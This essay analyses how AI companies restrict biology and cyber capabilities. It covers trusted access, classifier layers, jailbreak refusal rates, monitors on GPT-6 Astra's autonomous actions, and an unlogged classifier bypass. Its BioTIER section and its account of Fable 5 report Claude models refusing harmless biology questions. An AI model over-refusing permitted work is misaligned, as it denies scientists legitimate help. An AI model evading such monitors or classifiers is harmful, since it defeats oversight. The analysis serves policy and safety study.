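Trusted access is a deliberate exception to the other safeguards for people who need what a company's filters block. In 2025, Anthropic tried to identify these users by manually checking whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

OpenAI went further and built a model for these customers, a life sciences reasoning model called GPT-Rosalind, which it launched in April 2026. The first organisations to qualify included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

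The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three requirements for access to GPT-Rosalind. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls for governance, compliance and preventing abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure, managed environments. At first, only enterprise customers in the United States could apply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription isn't enough to get access. OpenAI also reviews requests from government and public health teams, and runs a programme called Rosalind Biodefense for developers working on early detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

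Organisations that don't need the specialised model can apply for a separate tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for legitimate biological work with the company's ordinary models. Applicants must provide information about themselves and what they plan to do.

Vetting an organisation is easier than vetting a project. Checks on organisations should stop a lone amateur or a fake company, but they are less likely to stop a scientist at a real institution who intends harm. The FBI concluded that such a scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Limiting access to named users in a managed environment helps a bit, because it lets the employer find out who asked for what.

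### What a Critical rating added for Astra

OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cyber required more than the security and misuse safeguards that come with a High rating in biology.

The biggest change was that the safeguards had to cover development as well as release. A model that is good at hacking could do damage while still in training, whereas a biologist can't misuse a model until the company releases it. After pausing some training for two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment.

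OpenAI also had to guard against Astra acting on its own. Classifiers monitor the released model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action before the model continues, but for developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

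To prevent misuse, OpenAI used the same kinds of layers of safeguards as in biology but made them stronger. In its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk are refused a broader range of requests. At first, only a small group of testers had access for advanced security work, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

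The step from High to Critical doesn't account for all of this, because cyber, unlike biology, already requires safeguards against misalignment at High. The safeguards for a model rated Critical in biology might differ considerably from Astra's. They would presumably focus more on vetting and preventing theft, and less on keeping the model from breaking out of a test.

The rating is also a poor guide to the restrictions customers notice. Anthropic placed Fable 5 at the lower of its two biology thresholds but launched it with nearly all of biology blocked. OpenAI launched Astra at its highest level for cyber but reserved only the most advanced security work for selected users.

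### A fault behind a working filter

SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Some had all the production safeguards, and one had the biology classifiers off, which left only the model's own training to stop a dangerous request. The hazardous task was the one about the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

With the classifiers off, the early version refused 2.1% of requests, while comparable test versions of earlier models had refused all of them. GPT-6.2 sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. This reduces the direct risk, but SecureBio points out that users could still apply the help to something harmful.

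SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received an updated version on 6 November, eleven days before the release. This version refused every request on the task with its classifiers off. The classifiers blocked every request to all three versions with production safeguards.

Ordinary customers were therefore probably never exposed to this fault. But testing only the finished product would have produced a perfect score without revealing that one of the two layers was barely working. That layer would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

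This is a good argument for letting outsiders test each layer separately. It is weaker evidence that the repair was thorough, because the published refusal rate comes from the same benchmark that revealed the fault. The model could have learned to refuse the kinds of request in that benchmark without becoming more likely to refuse similar ones.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure in its August 2026 risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

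The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the monitoring that should have caught a classifier failure had no logs to check. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors".

After it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clear misuse.

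That is reassuring about obvious misuse but less so about careful misuse, because the review depended on a model recognising dangerous biology, and the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases showed how ordinary such work can look. Misuse is harder to rule out in the exercises, where an attacker would have blended in because everybody was asking for dangerous things. If the 30 transcripts came from the roughly 378 flagged ones, finding no problems in them shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most about one in ten of the 378 were a problem.

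Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. I think that's probably right, given how few people want to build such a weapon and how much else they would need. Still, the company raised its estimate of the risk at the time of its February report, which had overlooked these platforms, from very low to low.

Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights.

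Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were more likely to exist. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them entirely rather than found a clever way through them. He also noticed that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what is possible.

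Companies mostly test their classifiers by sending difficult requests through them. These tests can't detect traffic that bypasses the classifier. To find that traffic, someone has to list every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and testers, and check each one.

### Measuring refusals from both sides

A company can make a model look very safe by having it refuse everything. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present SecureBio's test for catching this. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts in three tiers:

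- 249 prompts cover a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse for general users.
- 149 cover dual-use research, which a model should refuse for general users but could answer for verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though many deal with topics close to the dangerous ones, and a model should answer them for everyone.

Each model got two scores: the share of the 398 hazardous prompts it refused and the share of the 144 harmless ones it answered. A model that refused everything would score 100% and 0%. Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. Unless the developer's filter blocked the request, three other AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A warning followed by the requested information counted as an answer.

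Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the lowest share of hazardous prompts, 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so it was mainly Anthropic's models that refused too much. They did so mostly on questions near the boundary between harmless and hazardous.

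The results also show how a rating affects refusals. Claude Opus 4, which got Anthropic's stronger protections, refused just over 90% of the hazardous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, which didn't, refused 28.1%.

OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B was the best of the models whose weights anyone can download, at 47.1%. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. The four best models also did badly on it, and it accounted for more than 40% of their mistakes. A company that compared its model only with its competitors' would have missed this weakness.

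BioTIER has clear limits as a test of whether safeguards hold. It measures a model's default response to a single message, so it shows more about what a company has decided its model should refuse than about how hard it is to get around those refusals. It also ignores whether answers are correct, so a weak model that confidently answers everything may score terribly but be little use to an attacker.

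### Safeguards change after release

A system card describes safeguards at about the time of release. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, a few weeks after the first run, three had changed a lot. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more large changes within a month.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
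|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9%, then 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5%, then 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2%, then 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2%, then 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Steady at about 99% | 37.3%, then 56.7% |
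| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5%, then about 80% | Slight increase, within 97–99% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement probably came from a new or stricter filter, because the model itself made all of the refusals in the first run, while blocks outside the model accounted for nearly all of them in the second. There was almost no loss on the harmless prompts, so a company can sometimes make a model safer without making it noticeably worse for everyone else.

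GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 moved the other way, toward a looser boundary. They had little room to improve on the harmless prompts because they already answered nearly all of them. The change may have helped legitimate scientists with dual-use questions, which this test counts as hazardous. But unless each company can tell those scientists apart from other users, it has given everyone the same answers.

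Claude Opus 5.5's score on harmless prompts changed the most. In one week, it rose from the equivalent of answering about 54 of the 144 prompts to about 82, while the model still refused almost every hazardous prompt. SecureBio traced both this change and the decline in Grok 4.7's refusals to blocks outside the models. A company can adjust those blocks in days without retraining anything, so it can quickly repair a fault or weaken a safeguard.

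## How much should a high biology rating restrict release?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter passed most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter and reported about 85% fewer of these "fallbacks" in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

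The model's biology rating stayed the same throughout, so how much to block was a separate decision.

### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons the company no longer trusted that approach. The company worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

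When it loosened the filter, Anthropic added that beneficial and harmful projects can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", but it didn't support this claim with a comparison to rival models.

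Users complained immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned about the rerouting. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke, and one person said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users' sessions stopped halfway through harmless tasks.

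The 85% reduction mostly helped people with basic questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and confirms that requests about life sciences research and development still go to the company's Opus models. Far more people want to understand a blood test than to design a protein, so a company can remove most of its false alarms without helping virologists.

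Anthropic has given cyber defenders more access. It now lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not build exploits for them, which is a fairly natural boundary between defence and attack. Biology often has no such boundary, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to grow the same virus. This is a reason to expect broad blocks to last longer in biology, even if the two fields were equally dangerous.

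### Four release policies

Companies can choose between four broad policies for a model with a high biology rating:

| Policy | Who has used it | What a virologist gets from the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with narrow blocks | Anthropic before Fable 5 | Help with most things outside a short list of weapons-related topics |
| Release to everyone, with broad blocks and trusted access | Anthropic since June 2026 | A less capable model's answer, or the best model's answer after vetting |
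| Release to vetted users only | Anthropic with Mythos Preview, because of its hacking skills; OpenAI with GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model | Nothing without approval |
| No release | No leading developer, on biology grounds | Nothing |

OpenAI's main models fall between the first two policies. Anyone can use them, and they answer nearly all harmless biology questions, but the company offers selected institutions a less restricted version. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

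SecureBio supports a policy close to the second, but with a narrower block that would let everyone ask harmless questions, even those near the boundary. Many scientists who complain about Fable would probably accept this, because they object mainly to blocks on harmless questions.

The third policy makes more sense for a specialised model than for a general one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations would have access to Mythos after an expansion in June. Vetting that many organisations takes a lot of work, but they are a tiny number of users for a product that can also draft contracts and write software. Most people never ask such a model about advanced biology, so keeping all of them out mainly to stop a few sacrifices much of the model's benefit. Broad blocks on biology questions would let most people use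 the model but would hinder biologists.

The case for not releasing a model depends on the safeguards being too weak to contain it, as they may be against a determined state. But a state could still try to steal the weights of a model that a company keeps for internal use, so withholding the model does much more to stop ordinary customers and small groups than to stop a spy agency.

### What the blocks cost

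*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like compound helps laboratories remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes infections easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

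Quick, an expert in the subject, scored two of the open models at 85% and Opus 5 at 75%. One of the two, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5. However, the 85% scores came from runs at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran at high effort. With every model at high effort, the four open ones scored between 60% and 75%, so none beat Opus 5. The test also had only one question and one grader, Quick, who had written the question. It is good evidence that a block can stop routine work and that a substitute is cheap, but it can't show which model is best at biology.

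The refusal also shows that biologists can lose their fallback model. Anthropic had told them to use its Opus models because Fable was closed to them, then gave Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. In early November, Opus 5.5 still left more than two in five of SecureBio's harmless prompts unanswered. Many of those prompts come close to hazardous topics, so a student with textbook questions should have less trouble, but a lot of professional biology comes close to those topics too.

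Trusted access can ease the burden of restrictions for those who get it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations had access, and the company had enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites researchers to apply. Large drug companies can easily handle an application and a security review, but a small university laboratory may not have anyone to do the paperwork. A laboratory outside the United States may have to wait longer, whatever its record.

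Nobody seems to have measured how much research the blocks have delayed or prevented. Complaints show that the blocks have hindered some research, but they are a poor measure of how much, because people who get a good answer from the fallback model have no reason to write about it.

### What researchers stand to gain

Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, to speed up parts of their drug research about tenfold. It also reports that in one study the model produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets without human help.

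Mythos 5.1 designed molecules to bind to 12 targets, and outside laboratories tested the designs. Nearly 50% of them worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory that wants ten working molecules would need to make about 20 designs with the model's help and between 67 and 100 without it.

These figures overstate what a blocked scientist loses, because that scientist can still use Opus, a less capable model. In the one direct comparison Anthropic provides, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, without knowing which model had written them. But some of the results in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* came from a combination of Mythos and Opus, so the weaker models can evidently do part of this work.

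Faster design also doesn't speed up a whole drug programme by the same factor. Suppose a programme takes ten years, including six months of design (both figures are invented). Making design ten times faster would save 5.4 months, or 4.5% of the total. Anthropic says many of the obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations. Better molecules might fail less often later, which could be worth more than the time saved, but it takes years to find out.

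Even small gains add up across thousands of laboratories, and a drug that arrives five months sooner can save many lives. A company that counts only the harm its filters prevent will therefore make them too broad.

### Does restricting one model help?

The marginal-risk argument is the most serious challenge to broad blocks. If an attacker can download a similar model and remove its safeguards, a filter on Fable stops only people who obey the rules. The filter may even make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor a scientist who switches to an open model.

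How strong this argument is depends on how far behind the open models are. In cyber, several organisations have measured the gap:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November matches Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks.

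There is much less evidence of this kind for biology. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body for AI, examined a leading open Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the US models tested, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this finding shows only how willing the model was to help with biology.

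CAISI's other results suggest that open models may be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, the hacking test, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the scores were 91.4% and 92.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the science test is nearly saturated, so the models could still differ greatly on harder work.

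CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber. Neither body seems to have published a score for a leading open model on dangerous biology.

The best available figure is for an old model, DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, gives it a score of 38.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31% for this test, but far below GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61%.

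CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. By then, OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High in biology for five months. If biological ability roughly tracks general ability, people can already download a model at about OpenAI's High level and remove its safeguards. A government test could confirm or refute this inference fairly cheaply. The think tank's report recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. A useful assessment would have to cover biological ability as well as refusals.

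Delaying access is useful even if open models always catch up. Suppose that unrestricted access to a new capability would add $20 billion a year in expected harm (an invented figure). Restricting access for the six months before an open model matches the capability would avoid $10 billion in expected harm. Governments and companies can also use the time to prepare, although six months helps more in cyber, where defenders can patch software, than in biology, where they may need a new vaccine.

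The gap also depends partly on what the leading companies do. Anthropic tries to stop competitors from training models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, because those competitors could then release models with similar abilities but without safeguards. Governments may also limit open releases. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts think China could soon change its rules as its open models approach the frontier.

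The marginal-risk argument therefore supports allowing help that open models already give competently. It gives little support for opening up abilities that only the newest closed models have, which are the ones most relevant to CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level. A sensible filter would block few ordinary laboratory questions and be strict about frontier design work. Anthropic's August change moved in that direction, but the company would need better tests of open models to know where the filter should become strict.

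### Specialised biological design models

Besides chatbots, biologists can use biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. These models can predict what a sequence will do or generate a new one. Bettelheim and Owens report that the university researchers who criticised developers for releasing such models without basic safety assessments also warned that AI can help design viral genomes and forecast how pathogens evolve.

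The safeguards that companies put on chatbots don't suit these models well. A user enters a sequence and gets a sequence or a number back, so there may be no conversation that reveals a bad intention. Many developers are academic groups that publish the weights, and they can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

Size-based rules tend to miss them as well. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six times the product of those numbers:

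6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 45 times as many as this model used. A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, low enough to cover this model, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

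Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Bettelheim and Owens report that experts have warned about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Restricting a small amount of such data would affect fewer scientists than restricting a whole model, but someone who has the data can use it to train an open model further.

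Some experts prefer specialised systems because, unlike agents, they can't plan and act on their own. That is a reasonable argument about losing control of AI systems, but not about misuse, because a general model can now operate a specialised one. Mythos 5 chose and ran protein design tools without help, and GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt published biological tools from the papers describing them. A novice who could never have used such tools may now only need to ask a general model to run them.

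The most dangerous biological design models should have a safety assessment before release, but not every design model needs a chatbot's filters, because most are harmless. A model that predicts the shape of a protein shouldn't face the same rules as one that designs viruses. Blocks on molecular design in general-purpose models also provide some protection by making the specialised tools harder for unskilled people to use.

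### Who should decide?

At present, a company usually makes the first decision about releasing its own model. Laws and official codes set conditions for that decision, but they mostly don't require a regulator to approve the release in advance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats biology and cyber similarly. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess both risks, along with loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to release a model that fails them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

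California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its threshold for both biology and cyber is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In biology the model must give expert-level assistance with a weapon, while in cyber it must carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's definitions also focus on assistance in biology and automation in cyber.

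California's lawmakers also addressed part of the marginal-risk argument. A company can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are AI models of this kind, such as a competitor's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. State legislators first passed a version that banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that dropped the ban. In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems.

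Tom Inglesby has called for national security reviews of the most powerful models. Bettelheim and Owens also report growing calls for government review, possibly centred on CAISI, to replace voluntary consultations between companies and officials. Governments have intelligence about weapons programmes that no company can see, and unlike the companies that now rate their own models, they have no product to sell.

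But the US government's intervention in June 2026 shows how badly a review can go without clear rules. Three days after Fable 5's launch, officials ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company believed the concern was a narrow way around the model's cyber safeguards, which had revealed only minor, known flaws. To comply, it shut off the model for everyone. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported in early July that access had been restored.

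This account comes mostly from Anthropic, and officials may have known something they couldn't share. Even a justified order of this kind would work poorly for biology, because nationality is a weak predictor of whether a scientist is dangerous and many American laboratories depend on foreign researchers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

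Anthropic wants officials to be able to block the release of an unsafe model through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its position is therefore closer to Inglesby's than its dispute with the government might suggest. In biology, the hard part would be establishing the technical facts, because reviewers would have the same inconclusive tests as the companies, at least until they developed better ones.

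### Would controls on DNA and laboratories do more?

An attacker who uses a model to design a pathogen still has to make it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. If those companies check orders and customers, they can stop a dangerous project whether the attacker used a closed model, an open model or no AI at all. Honest scientists placing ordinary orders may never notice the checks.

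On this view, it is odd to block thousands of harmless questions while leaving gaps in the checks on DNA orders. Many suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when several of them formed an industry group to do so. In its 2024 framework, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The framework did not cover privately funded buyers, and the White House ordered a rewrite in May 2025. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed a law that would make screening mandatory.

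These controls also have weaknesses. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check orders, possibly in another country. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, so screening does little against the well-resourced teams that CB-2 concerns. Some toxins come from plants or animals and require no DNA order. The university researchers also warned that AI can help design sequences that screening software fails to recognise. GPT-6 Astra, tested without its safeguards, met both of SecureBio's criteria on a test of this kind.

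That last problem means companies can't relax their models' safeguards just because suppliers check the DNA. A model that helps people get past the checks weakens a protection that covers every other model too, so help with evading them is one of the few topics where a strict block is easy to justify. Suppliers can update their software when they learn of a gap, but nobody can update the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

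Mandatory screening would probably do more than broad chatbot filters to stop novices and small groups from making known pathogens, while hindering biologists much less. Limits on the strongest models matter more for novel threats from expert teams, because those teams are better able to evade screening. Congress may take years to pass a screening law, while an AI company can change a filter within days, so filters will have to provide some of the protection until a law passes.
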